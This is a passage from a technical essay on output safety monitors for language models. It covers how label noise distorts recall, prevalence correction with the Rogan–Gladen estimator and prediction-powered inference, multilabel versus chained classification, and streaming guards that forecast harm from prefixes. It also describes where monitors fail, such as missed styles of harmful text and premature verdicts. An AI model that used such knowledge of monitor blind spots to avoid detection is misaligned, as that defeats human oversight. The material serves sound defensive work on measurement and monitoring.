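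When bad outputs are rare, even a low rate of wrong human labels can badly distort a monitor's measured accuracy. If 1,000 of 10 million outputs are bad, annotators who catch all of them but also mark one acceptable output in 1,000 as bad would mark 10,999 outputs. A perfect monitor would flag only the 1,000 that are bad, so its measured recall would be 9%. Having two more annotators check each output marked as bad would remove most of this error and add little work, since there are few such outputs.

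Human labels are expensive, so many fast monitors get their labels from a slower model instead. *MUSES* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter classifier that sorts citations in scientific papers by role. Its developers trained and tuned it on about 105,000 labels from a larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and tested it on 1,202 citations labelled by people. Its recall was 0.93 and its precision was 0.63. The human-labelled set contained more of the target class than a random sample would, so precision in ordinary use is probably lower.

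If the developers had tested the classifier only on the larger model's labels, "accuracy" would have meant agreement with that model. Suppose a slow judge is right 95% of the time and a fast monitor agrees with it 95% of the time. The monitor's real accuracy could be anywhere from 90%, if it disagrees only where the judge is right, to 100%, if it disagrees only where the judge is wrong. Measuring agreement also can't detect a kind of harm that both of them miss. Tamkin and colleagues accepted this risk when they treated ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the truth in checking Anthropic's classifiers. They had some grounds for doing so, because the model's ratings of how concerning each of 200 conversations was had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings.

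### Stopping one output and counting many

A service may use a monitor to stop individual harmful outputs or to measure how common a kind of output is, for instance to find out whether leaks of personal data have increased since the last update. These two tasks require different qualities in a monitor. False alarms and misses partly cancel in a count, and an operator who knows how often each occurs can correct for them, but when the aim is to stop harmful outputs, a false alarm about one response does not make up for a miss in another.

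*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) includes a classifier whose uncorrected count is much too high. For conversations in which the user is mainly expressing something, rather than asking for information or getting a task done, its recall was 0.78 and its precision 0.35. The number of correctly flagged conversations equals recall times the true count, and also precision times the flagged count. In the sample the researchers checked, the classifier therefore flagged 0.78/0.35, or about 2.2, times as many conversations as belonged in the category. The researchers treat the classifier's figure as an upper bound.

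The general correction takes three steps. Let θ be the true share of bad outputs, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The flagged outputs consist of hits and false alarms:

flagged rate = r·θ + f·(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

flagged rate = f + (r − f)·θ

and therefore

θ = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM judges.

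If a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 2% of outputs, the true rate of harmful outputs is 0.01/0.79, or 1.27%. If the false-positive rate is really 1.5%, the true rate is 0.005/0.785, or 0.64%, so an error of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate about halves the estimate. An error of ten percentage points in recall matters much less, since a recall of 70% would give 1.45%.

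The operator therefore has to know the false-positive rate precisely. Ten false alarms in a test of 1,000 harmless outputs are compatible with a rate of about 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 outputs and the same proportion of false alarms, the range narrows to 0.8–1.2%, but the true rate of harmful outputs could still be anywhere from 1.0% to 1.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that compares comments from peer reviews, and estimates its false-positive rate from three errors in 94 cases, or 3.2%. When the classifier flags less than 3.2% of a set, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replace with zero. They also recalculate the result thousands of times with slightly different error rates, so that the published interval reflects the uncertainty of an estimate based on three errors.

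False positives distort the estimated rate of a harm more when the harm is rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that go to posts that break its rules. An LLM labels the posts, which come from users rather than a model. If the true rate is 0.1% and the labeller's false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flagged posts are false positives, and with 90% recall the uncorrected estimate is 90% too high. Missed posts can lower the estimate by at most the share missed, here 10%. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling prompts to keep false positives as low as possible while recall stays acceptable. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, and as a rule of thumb corrects it once the false-positive rate reaches about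 a tenth of the measured rate.

Correction can't produce a reliable estimate if the monitor hardly responds to harmful outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge with a recall of roughly 20% that checked an AI agent handling transactions. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and the formula can't produce a useful estimate from a flagged rate of zero.

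The correction also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in today's traffic as they were in testing. An update to the monitored model can make that assumption false, because the new model may write harmful text in a style that the monitor detects less often. The flagged rate would then fall, and the operator could conclude that the new model is safer.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a small audit

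An operator who audits a random sample of current traffic doesn't have to assume that old error rates still hold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for combining a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine predictions. The method makes no assumptions about how the machine works. For a simple rate, it amounts to this:

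estimate = flagged rate in all traffic + (true rate in the audit − flagged rate in the audit)

Suppose the monitor flags 2.00% of a million outputs. People check a random sample of 10,000 from the full million and find that 1.30% are harmful. The monitor flagged 2.02% of that sample. The estimated share of harmful outputs is 2.00% + (1.30% − 2.02%), or 1.28%. This is slightly lower than the sample's 1.30% because the monitor flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full million.

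This doesn't always improve on the audit alone. With 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the false alarms add about as much random error as the hits remove. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the monitor's labels a weight chosen from the data. In this example the best weight is about one half, and checking about 6,000 outputs by hand then gives the same random error as checking 10,000 without the monitor. When harm is rare and the monitor has labelled far more outputs than people have, the method reduces the number of human checks needed by a fraction roughly equal to recall × precision. Here that is 0.8 × 0.51, or about 40%. For monitor A in the first example it is 0.9 × 0.009, which is less than 1%.

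At that rate, a random audit sample of 10,000 outputs would contain only about one harmful one. Pinterest samples suspicious posts more often and then gives them less weight. If the system is ten times as likely to pick one post as another, it counts that post one tenth as much, which cancels the bias. Dobi and colleagues report that this raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by number of views alone. But in their simulation, a very strong preference for suspicious posts made the uncertainty 2.9 times as large as a moderate preference did, because a few posts with low scores then carried most of the weight. An operator could use a cheap monitor's scores in the same way to choose which model outputs people should check.

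### Clio and its successors

Anthropic built Clio to count what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. A small model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the task the user wanted done. The system then turns each summary into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and groups similar summaries. A larger model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices. Clio works on stored conversations, so it isn't used for real-time blocking, but it shows how well cheap labels can be used to count types of conversation.

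Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries to be accurate. In a larger test, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects in 15 languages, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. On a similar set about harmful subjects, with 18 categories, it assigned 84% correctly. The 84% result is more relevant to a safety monitor, although Tamkin and colleagues think part of the gap arose because the model that wrote the harmful conversations was evasive, which made the test data worse.

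An accuracy of 94% is enough for common categories but not for rare ones. If the errors fell evenly on the other categories, each would wrongly receive about 0.3% of all conversations. That would hardly matter for a category that really contained 5% of conversations, but one that really contained 0.01% would appear about thirty times too large. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare patterns such as a single case of extreme misuse, and Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups.

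Later studies from Anthropic use the same framework with other labels. *Values in the Wild* (2025) used a language model to filter 700,000 conversations and kept the 44.0% that it labelled as calling for subjective judgement. Human reviewers found the filter 94% accurate. If it were equally accurate on conversations that did and did not call for such judgement, the Rogan–Gladen formula would change 44.0% to 43.2%, so the errors barely affect the estimate when the label is this common. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) sorted conversations into five types of collaboration, and human raters judged that 90.7% had received the best label. Raters who see a proposed label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves, so this figure could be somewhat too high.

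Clio's privacy rules also make it difficult to audit. In the study of economic tasks, raters read conversations on which users had sent feedback, because Anthropic's policy allows staff to read those. The researchers acknowledge that such conversations probably differ from ordinary ones, whereas prediction-powered inference needs an audit sample drawn from the traffic itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for conversations in which reliance on an AI could weaken a person's grip on reality or their own judgement, used automated classifiers with no human review of the raw transcripts. The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic matters most for such a rare and disputed category, but these privacy rules make it the hardest figure to measure.

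## Independent labels and labels that depend on one another

A monitor often must give the same text several labels, such as one for each category of harm. Independent labelling assigns each label without regard to the others, which is fast because a computer can assign them all at once. Conditioned labelling assigns them one after another and takes the earlier labels into account.

Let x be the text, and let y₁ and y₂ be two labels, each equal to 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. The two methods calculate the probability of a pair of labels as follows, where the vertical bar means "given":

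independent: P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x)

conditioned: P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁)

The conditioned formula is the product rule of probability, which holds for any two labels. The independent formula is correct only if, given the text, one label carries no further information about the other.

Each part of the independent formula depends only on the text, so the monitor can compute both parts at the same time. A conditioned monitor can't start on y₂ until it has assigned y₁. If each label takes 10 milliseconds, then thirty labels take 10 milliseconds in parallel, given enough hardware, and 300 milliseconds one after another.

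### A worked example

Suppose a response states the dose at which a common painkiller becomes dangerous. Label A is "drug misuse" and label B is "self-harm". The monitor can't tell from the text which applies, and among responses that look like this one, the correct labels are distributed as follows:

| | B applies | B doesn't apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A applies | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A doesn't apply | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
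| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

An independent monitor uses only the totals. A has a probability of 0.60 and B of 0.55, so the monitor assigns both labels, which is correct only 20% of the time. A conditioned monitor also starts by assigning A. It then calculates the probability of B given A, which is 0.20/0.60, or one third, so it leaves B out. Assigning A alone is correct 40% of the time, and no other answer is correct more often.

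But the independent monitor gets more individual labels right. Both monitors are right about A 60% of the time, but the independent monitor is right about B 55% of the time, compared with 45% for the conditioned monitor. Their average accuracies are therefore 57.5% and 52.5%. Which monitor is better depends on whether the service needs the whole set of labels to be correct or as many individual labels as possible to be correct.

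In conditioned labelling, an early mistake can also cause later ones. If the monitor wrongly leaves out A, the probability of B rises to 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%, and the monitor assigns B. A response that should have had only label A is then missing A and wrongly labelled B.

### When independence costs nothing

Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Bayes Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains*, show that the example follows a general pattern. The expected number of wrong labels is

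P(A is wrong) + P(B is wrong)

and this sum is correct however strongly the labels depend on each other, because averages always add. Each term involves only one label. The monitor therefore makes the sum as small as possible by assigning every label whose own probability is above one half, and knowing how the labels are related can't improve on that. Researchers call the share of wrong labels the Hamming loss.

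If only a completely correct set counts, the best answer is the most probable combination, which can't always be determined from the labels' separate probabilities. Choosing each label separately gives the same answer if the labels are independent given the text, or if one combination has a probability above one half. For example, if "A alone" had a probability of 0.55, A would apply at least 55% of the time and B would be absent at least 55% of the time, so separate labelling would also give "A alone". Treating the labels as independent can therefore reduce whole-set accuracy only when no combination is more likely than not, and the loss is always less than 50 percentage points (it is 20 in the earlier example).

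Most texts probably contain enough information for the monitor to decide each label separately. Dembczyński and colleagues distinguish dependence between labels across all texts from dependence that remains once the text is given. Threats and insults may often occur together in a service's traffic, but that alone is no reason to use conditioned labelling. If a message clearly contains both, the monitor can recognise each from the text. One label helps to decide the other only when the text is ambiguous, like the one about the painkiller.

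This result assumes exact probabilities, but real classifiers only estimate them. According to *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022), dozens of published experiments found that modelling labels together reduced Hamming loss too, although in theory it shouldn't be necessary. One plausible reason is that a classifier with few training examples can use an easy label to help predict a hard one. Predicting labels independently may therefore reduce accuracy even on individual labels, particularly for categories with little training data.

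When there are many categories, most labels don't apply to a given text, so a monitor that never assigns any label still has high per-label accuracy. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) warns that such a classifier is often hard to beat on Hamming loss.

A service that blocks text often needs neither measure, because it only has to determine whether at least one harmful label applies. In the example, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.05, or 95%. A monitor that multiplied the separate probabilities would get 1 − 0.40 × 0.45, or 82%. Many monitors, including PGuard, instead compare each category's score with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.7 for both categories, the scores of 0.60 and 0.55 would both fall short, and the service would release a response with a 95% chance of breaking at least one of its rules. The developer can train one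 more independent label, "any harm", to avoid this without slowing the monitor down.

### Total correlation

Total correlation measures the information that a monitor discards when it treats labels as independent. For two labels it is

C = H(y₁ | x) + H(y₂ | x) − H(y₁, y₂ | x)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. (A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.) In the painkiller example, the uncertainty is 0.971 bits about A and 0.993 bits about B, which adds up to 1.964. The uncertainty about the pair is only 1.739 bits, because each label helps to predict the other. The difference, about 0.22 bits, is the total correlation.

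*On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* (2022) uses this quantity to explain why translation systems that produce all the words of a sentence at once have trouble learning. More recent work applies it to diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at each step. The mathematics is the same for labels. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that the error of an independent prediction has two parts:

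error = total correlation + the errors in the separate probabilities

More training data can reduce the errors in the separate probabilities but not the total correlation, which remains even if every probability is exactly right.

However, the "error" in this formula concerns probabilities, and a large total correlation need not lead to wrong labels. Suppose A and B keep their probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, but both labels apply 55% of the time, A alone 5% and neither 40%. The total correlation is now 0.74 bits, more than three times as large as before. An independent monitor still outputs both labels, and it loses no accuracy because that is now the most likely combination. It only underestimates the probability of that combination, giving 0.33 instead of 0.55.

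Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* that a monitor's separate label probabilities limit the total correlation but don't determine it. If two labels have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, it could be anything from 0 to 0.74 bits. The practical test is to train an independent and a conditioned monitor on the same data and compare their errors, using whichever measure matters for the service.

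If the test shows a loss, the developer may not have to condition every label on every other. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) finds that predicting items in parallel does the most damage when they depend strongly on each other, which suggests handling only those items together. A monitor could treat drug misuse and self-harm as one question with four possible answers: neither, drug misuse alone, self-harm alone, or both. It would then get the probability of every combination in a single step, with no loss of speed. This works only for small groups, because each extra label doubles the number of answers. Nine labels have 512 combinations, and 29 have more than 500 million. PGuard is a partial example, because each of its nine classifiers chooses among the categories in one group of risks, but the groups remain independent.

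### Classifier chains

*Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) reviews the best-known method for conditioning labels on one another, the classifier chain. Each label has its own yes-or-no classifier. The first classifier receives only the text, and each later one also receives all the labels assigned so far.

A chain fixes each label before predicting the next, so it can miss the best combination even if all its probabilities are exact. Dembczyński and colleagues give an example with three labels, here called A, B and C. The correct answer is C alone 40% of the time, A and B together 35%, and A and C together 25%. The chain starts with A and assigns it, because its probability is 60%. Given A, the probability of B is 0.35/0.60, or 58%, so the chain assigns B as well, which rules out C. Its answer is correct 35% of the time, less often than C alone. Independent labelling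 would do worse than either, because it would assign A and C, which is correct only 25% of the time.

The monitor would have to compare every combination of labels to be sure of finding the best one. Dembczyński and colleagues consider this practical for up to about 15 labels, which have 32,768 combinations.

Chains have another weakness that comes from training. The classifiers learn from examples with the correct earlier labels, but in use they receive the chain's own predictions, some of which are wrong. If each classifier errs independently with probability ε, the chance that the classifier in position *j* receives only correct labels is

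(1 − ε)^(*j* − 1)

With an error rate of 5%, that chance is 63% for the tenth label and 24% for the 29th. Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019) give this formula in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* but consider it optimistic, since a classifier that receives wrong labels will probably make more mistakes.

They tested this by training chains in 500 random label orders on three standard datasets and comparing the error at each position with that of independent classifiers. On two of the datasets, the chains did worse from the start, and the gap grew with each position. On the third, the chains did better at the first few positions and worse later.

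Senge and colleagues also created artificial data in which they could set how strongly the labels depended on each other. With weak dependence, chains were already worse than independent classifiers at five labels. With strong dependence, chains were better, but the advantage disappeared beyond about 15 labels. These classifiers learned from only 50 examples each, so they made many mistakes, which the chain passed on. A monitor with hundreds of thousands of training examples should lose less accuracy this way.

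If the labels don't depend on each other, chaining neither helps nor does much harm, since the classifiers learn to ignore the earlier labels. If they do, the developer can reduce the harm by putting the easiest labels first, or by training each classifier on the predictions it will actually receive. Running several chains in different orders and taking a majority vote also helps, but ten chains require ten times the computation of one.

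A guard model that writes out its verdict works much like a chain, because each word depends on the words before it. Qwen3Guard writes its safety verdict first and the categories next. Once it has written "Safe", it will almost certainly write "None" for the categories, even if it would have named the right category if it had written the categories first. A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict forms a longer chain, because the verdict depends on everything written before it.

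### Labels along a text

A streaming monitor can also label each token with or without using earlier tokens. The three versions of PGuard allow a direct comparison, since one is stateless and the other two keep a memory of earlier text, as running averages or in a small recurrent network.

The table gives the average F1 that *PGuard* reports when the three versions monitor models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The lower half covers prompts about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

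| Test and monitored model | Stateless | Running averages | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, Qwen3-8B | 0.815 | 0.858 | 0.845 |
| Responses, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.795 | 0.833 | 0.860 |
| Responses, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.863 |
| Responses, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.819 | 0.839 | 0.857 |
| Cyber and CBRN prompts, Qwen3-8B | 0.708 | 0.747 | 0.704 |
| Cyber and CBRN prompts, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.833 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
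| Cyber and CBRN prompts, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.816 | 0.807 | 0.752 |
| Cyber and CBRN prompts, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.765 | 0.812 | 0.761 |

Both kinds of memory improved the score on responses for all four models, by 2 to 6.5 points. The effect was much smaller on ordinary prompts. For Qwen3-8B, the score rose from 0.824 to 0.827 with running averages and to 0.830 with the recurrent network. For the largest model, running averages lowered the score slightly.

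The stateless version does so well because it still gets context from the current hidden state. The hidden state at token 200, for example, already summarises the 199 tokens before it, even though the version doesn't use its own earlier scores or the earlier hidden states.

However, that summary is used to predict the next token, so it may not preserve everything a monitor needs. If a response gives a dangerous instruction and then moves on to something harmless, the later hidden states may contain little information about the instruction. With a prompt, by contrast, the monitor can take its score at the end, where the model has to infer what the user wants in order to answer. This difference may explain why memory helps more with responses than with prompts.

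Memory also makes the scores steadier. In one set of tests in *PGuard*, about 93% of the texts flagged using running averages had at least 50 consecutive tokens with a score above 0.5, compared with only 60–69% for the stateless version. Brief spikes in the score can cause false alarms, and the stateless version raised more of them. When monitoring Qwen3-8B, it wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless responses from two collections designed to provoke false alarms, compared with 4.5% for either version with memory. The versions with memory therefore achieved a higher F1 without raising more false alarms. But they also have extra learned layers, which may account for some of the improvement.

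The cyber and CBRN results vary too much between models to show that memory is generally harmful for these subjects. The stateless version leads clearly on Qwen3.5-9B, but PGuard with running averages beats it on two of the four models. Only the recurrent network trails the stateless version on all four, and on two of them the gap is less than half a point. On Qwen3.5-9B, 3.7 of the 6 points between the stateless version and running averages come from just two of the twelve prompt sets, the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a collection of questions about hazardous knowledge. A developer who cares about these risks should test both versions on the model they plan to monitor.

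PGuard's memory has two advantages over a classifier chain. It holds information from earlier hidden states instead of earlier verdicts, so a wrong verdict at one token does not feed into the next, though a misleading passage can still affect later scores. Processing tokens in order also loses no parallelism when monitoring a streamed response, because the tokens arrive one at a time anyway. For responses, the memory seems worth the slight slowdown.

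The monitor can also get its memory from the model it is built on. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard with 0.8 billion parameters that scores each token of a response with a single linear layer. That layer keeps no memory between tokens, but 18 of the guard's 24 layers are recurrent and carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. The previous version of HaloGuard wrote its label in words. The developers dropped this approach for streaming because writing a label after every token would have multiplied the computation by the length of the label.

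### Extracting items in parallel

A general language model extracts items from a text by writing a list in which each item depends on the ones before it. If a response contains 40 items and each takes 10 tokens to write, the list takes 5 seconds at 80 tokens a second. The model can use the earlier items to avoid repeating itself, but it can also misquote an item or invent one.

GLiNER is a family of small models that extract items from a text without generating new text. They take the text and descriptions of the items to find, such as "person" or "address", and score every short stretch of text (a span) against every description. A 300-word text has about 3,500 spans of 12 words or fewer, which a GPU can score in parallel. Such a model can choose the wrong span, but it can't return words that aren't in the text. *GLiNER2* (2025) extends the method to classification, so one model can label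 a text and extract from it in the same pass.

*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) adapts GLiNER2 to safety monitoring and compares the result with much larger guard models that generate their verdicts as text. The table shows the time per request on one GPU and the F1 on two public collections, Aegis 2.0 (prompts and responses) and PolyGuard (many languages).

| Monitor | Parameters | Seconds per request | Aegis prompts | Aegis responses | PolyGuard responses |
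|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, compact | 147 million | 0.020 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.485 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.744 | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.661 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 0.051 | 0.864 | 0.804 | 0.792 |

The compact model is 37 times as fast as WildGuard and almost as accurate on the Aegis prompts. It is 7 to 18 points worse on responses, so the gain in speed is much less worthwhile for monitoring outputs. The loss can't all come from independent labelling, because WildGuard also has almost fifty times as many parameters.

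YuFeng-XGuard is slightly larger than WildGuard but takes only 0.051 seconds, enough time to write a few tokens at most. It can explain its verdicts, but presumably didn't in this test. WildGuard writes separate verdicts on the prompt, the response and whether the response is a refusal. Much of the difference in speed between these monitors therefore seems to come from how many tokens they write, so a service that wants a faster guard could start by having it write shorter verdicts.

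*Up to 36x Speedup* (2026) tests parallel extraction more fairly, by comparing two versions of the same models. The models extract fields, such as the total or the date, from images of forms and receipts. The ordinary versions write one field after another, and the modified versions fill in all the fields at once. The modified versions were more than 5 times as fast, and 36 times as fast on receipts with many fields. The researchers report that accuracy was equal or better. The theory of total correlation predicts this result for such documents, because the total and the date are both printed on the receipt. Once a model has the image, knowing the date hardly helps it to find the total. Telephone numbers and email addresses in a chatbot's response should be similar, but a list of the claims a response makes may not be, because where one claim ends affects where the next begins.

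Other comparisons favour parallel extraction, though they are less well controlled. *Small Language Model Makes an Effective Long Text Extractor* (2025) found that large language models took about ten times as long as span-based methods on long scientific papers, and reports the best accuracy for its own span-based model. *GLiNER-Relex* (2026) compares GPT-5-mini, a general model from OpenAI, with a small model that extracts items and the relations between them. The small model was faster by orders of magnitude and had the highest average F1 on four datasets, though this was only 25.6%. The time for GPT-5-mini also included sending each request over the internet and reasoning at its default setting.

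If a parallel extraction method considers every pair of start and end points, the number of spans grows with the square of the text's length, and a text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million. Limiting the length of a span prevents this growth. *ToMMeR* (2025) uses a window of 25 tokens, which is long enough for 99.8% of the items in its training data. It also reads the hidden states of a model that is already running, so it can identify names while that model writes, with almost no added delay.

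### When the pieces don't fit together

Because a span extractor scores each span separately, it may return a street, a city and a flat number as three items when the service needs a single address. Minko and colleagues tested five models on artificial Russian texts and counted an item as correct only if its start, end and type all matched. No model scored above 7% F1 on addresses. A simple program that merged neighbouring pieces raised the F1 scores to between 36% and 69%.

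The models returned addresses in pieces because of their training data as well as the independence of the labels. GLiNER Guard's training data contained about 26,000 streets and 25,000 cities but only 3,600 complete addresses. Merging pieces reduced the F1 for names from 85% to 61% in one model, probably because the merged pieces didn't match the full names.

How much this matters depends on what the service does with the items. If it blacks out addresses, it only needs to cover all the pieces of each one, and the original output may be good enough. But a service that counts how many addresses a model leaks needs each address to appear once. Counting is like the whole-set measure in the painkiller example, and blacking out is closer to the per-label measure.

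### Many questions in one call, or one call each

An operator who uses an LLM judge to check a response against twenty policies can put all the policies in one prompt or make twenty calls with one policy each. Separate calls produce independent labels. The single call is a form of conditioned labelling, because the judge writes each verdict after the earlier ones and may be influenced by them. For example, a judge that has just found three violations may be more likely to find a fourth.

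Here, checking each policy in a separate call is faster but costs more money. If each verdict takes 5 tokens, a single call for all twenty policies writes 100 tokens in sequence, which takes 1.25 seconds at 80 tokens a second. Twenty simultaneous calls write 5 tokens each, which takes 0.06 seconds. But every call has to read the response again. With a 500-token response and 100-token policies, the single call reads 2,500 tokens and the twenty calls read 12,000 in total.

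An operator can avoid most of the rereading by putting the response at the start of every prompt and the policy at the end. If the server can save its intermediate results for the response, it can reuse them for all twenty policies. The first call has to process the response before the other calls can reuse those results.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the cost of checking texts against a list of criteria with a separate call for each criterion and with calls that covered the whole list. It tested two commercial judges. Separate calls cost 1.82 times as much with Luna ($1.84 versus $1.01) and 1.56 times as much with DeepSeek. Without the discount for saved results, the ratios would have been 2.36 and 1.83. The cost rises much less than the number of calls because the judge has to write a verdict on every criterion either way, and written tokens make up a large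 part of the bill. Separate calls may well be worth the extra money for a service that needs quick verdicts.

Long policies can make separate calls necessary. *RubriX* (2026) notes that an LLM judge must process its whole list of scoring descriptions for every text, and that the list must fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. A judge with a 32,000-token window could fit at most 20 descriptions of 1,500 tokens each.

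A classifier can avoid rereading the policies altogether. One version of GLiNER Guard processes the text and the label descriptions separately and then compares the results, so the server can process the descriptions once and store them. The standard version processes text and descriptions together, which lets each affect how the model interprets the other. Minko and colleagues found almost no difference on safety labels, with an average F1 of 0.743 using stored descriptions and 0.738 for the standard version. The version with stored descriptions was clearly worse on names, at 64% against 75% before any merging.

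Neither compact version works well with new labels, though. When Minko and colleagues tested them on 77 kinds of banking request that were not in their training data, the two versions labelled only 1% and 8% of requests correctly, compared with 1.3% for guessing. A larger version, with 209 million parameters, reached 59%, and the general model GPT-4o reached 78%. An operator whose policies change often would therefore do better with the larger version or an LLM judge.

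## Labelling a response before it is finished, or without its prompt

A monitor that conditions its labels on one another has to wait for its earlier labels. If it needs the full context, it also has to wait for the model to finish the response. To avoid that second wait, it can label what the model has written so far. It can also save computation by reading the response without the prompt, which may be much longer than the response.

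### Tokens, sentences and whole responses

A monitor can check a response after every token, after every sentence, or once, when the model has finished. In the tests that *SentGuard* reports, the average response had 160 tokens in 16 short chunks ending at punctuation marks, so these options would require about 160, 16 and one check respectively.

Every check except the last has to work from a prefix, and the same prefix can continue in different ways. "To open a car without its key, start by" may lead to "calling your breakdown service" or to instructions for a thief. The model draws each token at random from its probabilities, so the continuation is often still undetermined at the time of the check. If 30 of every 100 responses with this opening turn out harmful, a monitor that stops all 100 also stops 70 harmless ones. If it lets them all continue, it has to recognise the 30 harmful ones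 later, when the user may already have read part of the harmful text.

### Detecting harm and forecasting it

A monitor that reads an unfinished response can be a detector, which labels whether the text so far is harmful, or a forecaster, which estimates how likely the finished response is to be harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector may label this safe because it contains no instructions yet, but a forecaster gives it a high score if most of its likely continuations are harmful. In the car example, a perfect detector would score the opening 0 and a perfect forecaster would score it 0.30.

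A perfect detector never wrongly stops a response, but it can't act until the harmful words exist, so a service without a buffer will already have shown some of them. A perfect forecaster can act sooner, but it will wrongly stop some responses. If it stops every response whose risk reaches 90%, up to one in ten of those would have ended harmlessly. Better training can't remove these mistakes, because the prefix doesn't determine how the response will end.

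The monitor will wrongly stop few harmless responses if its forecasts are accurate for the service's real traffic. If 1,000 of 10 million responses are harmful, and the monitor stops a response only when it forecasts at least a 90% chance of harm, accurate forecasts would lead it to wrongly stop at most about 111. But developers often train monitors on collections in which about half the responses are harmful. Suppose nine in ten prefixes that score 0.9 in such a collection lead to harm. If harmful responses are 10,000 times rarer than harmless ones in real traffic, and the same kinds of prefix occur, fewer than one in 1,000 prefixes with that score will lead to harm. The operator therefore can't treat the score as a probability.

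Wrong stops are also hard to count, because nobody can see how a stopped response would have ended. An operator can estimate their number by letting the model finish a sample of stopped responses without showing the user, then having people label the results. Forecasts don't help with extraction either, since a service can't black out a telephone number that the model hasn't written yet.

### How long a monitor has to wait for evidence

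In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that shows what an early verdict costs. It processes observations one at a time and stops as soon as it has enough evidence. For text, the evidence from one token is

ln(probability of the token in harmful text / probability of the token in harmless text)

The unit is the nat. A token that is 5% more probable in harmful text contributes about 0.05 nats, and a token that is more probable in harmless text contributes a negative amount. The test adds these up and stops with the verdict "harmful" at an upper limit or "harmless" at a lower one. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the share of harmful texts that the test may miss, the limits are approximately

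upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α))

With 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the upper limit is ln 90, or 4.50, and the lower limit is −2.29. On harmful text, the total ends at the upper limit 90% of the time and at the lower limit 10% of the time, so on average it ends at

0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29 = 3.82 nats

If harmful text yields 0.05 nats per token on average, the expected wait is 3.82/0.05, or about 76 tokens. Allowing only 0.1% false alarms raises the upper limit to 6.80 and the wait to about 118 tokens. Each further tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 41 tokens, or half a second at 80 tokens a second. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates has a shorter average wait, so a developer can shorten it only by accepting more errors or getting more evidence from each token.

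The calculation assumes that each token adds independent evidence, which is not true of text. After "hydrochloric", the word "acid" adds almost no new evidence. If every five tokens carry only one token's worth of new evidence, the wait at a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 76 tokens to about 380. In that case, a monitor that still counts every token in full will reach its limit of 4.50 nats with only 0.90 nats of actual evidence, and it will wrongly flag about 20% of harmless texts instead of 1%.

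Evidence also arrives unevenly. A response may contain three harmless paragraphs and then one clearly harmful sentence, and the wait starts only when the harmful part does. So a streaming monitor can't stop reading when it reaches the lower limit, as Wald's test does. It has to read every harmless response to the end, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. The figures of 76 and 118 tokens therefore illustrate how the wait grows, but do not predict it for any particular monitor.

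### What a monitor learns about unfinished text

The obvious way to build a streaming monitor is to run a monitor for finished responses on prefixes. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference*. They trained classifiers of three sizes on whole responses, then ran them on both whole responses and growing prefixes. They compared these classifiers with their own Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained for prefixes. The table gives the share of harmless responses that each one wrongly flagged.

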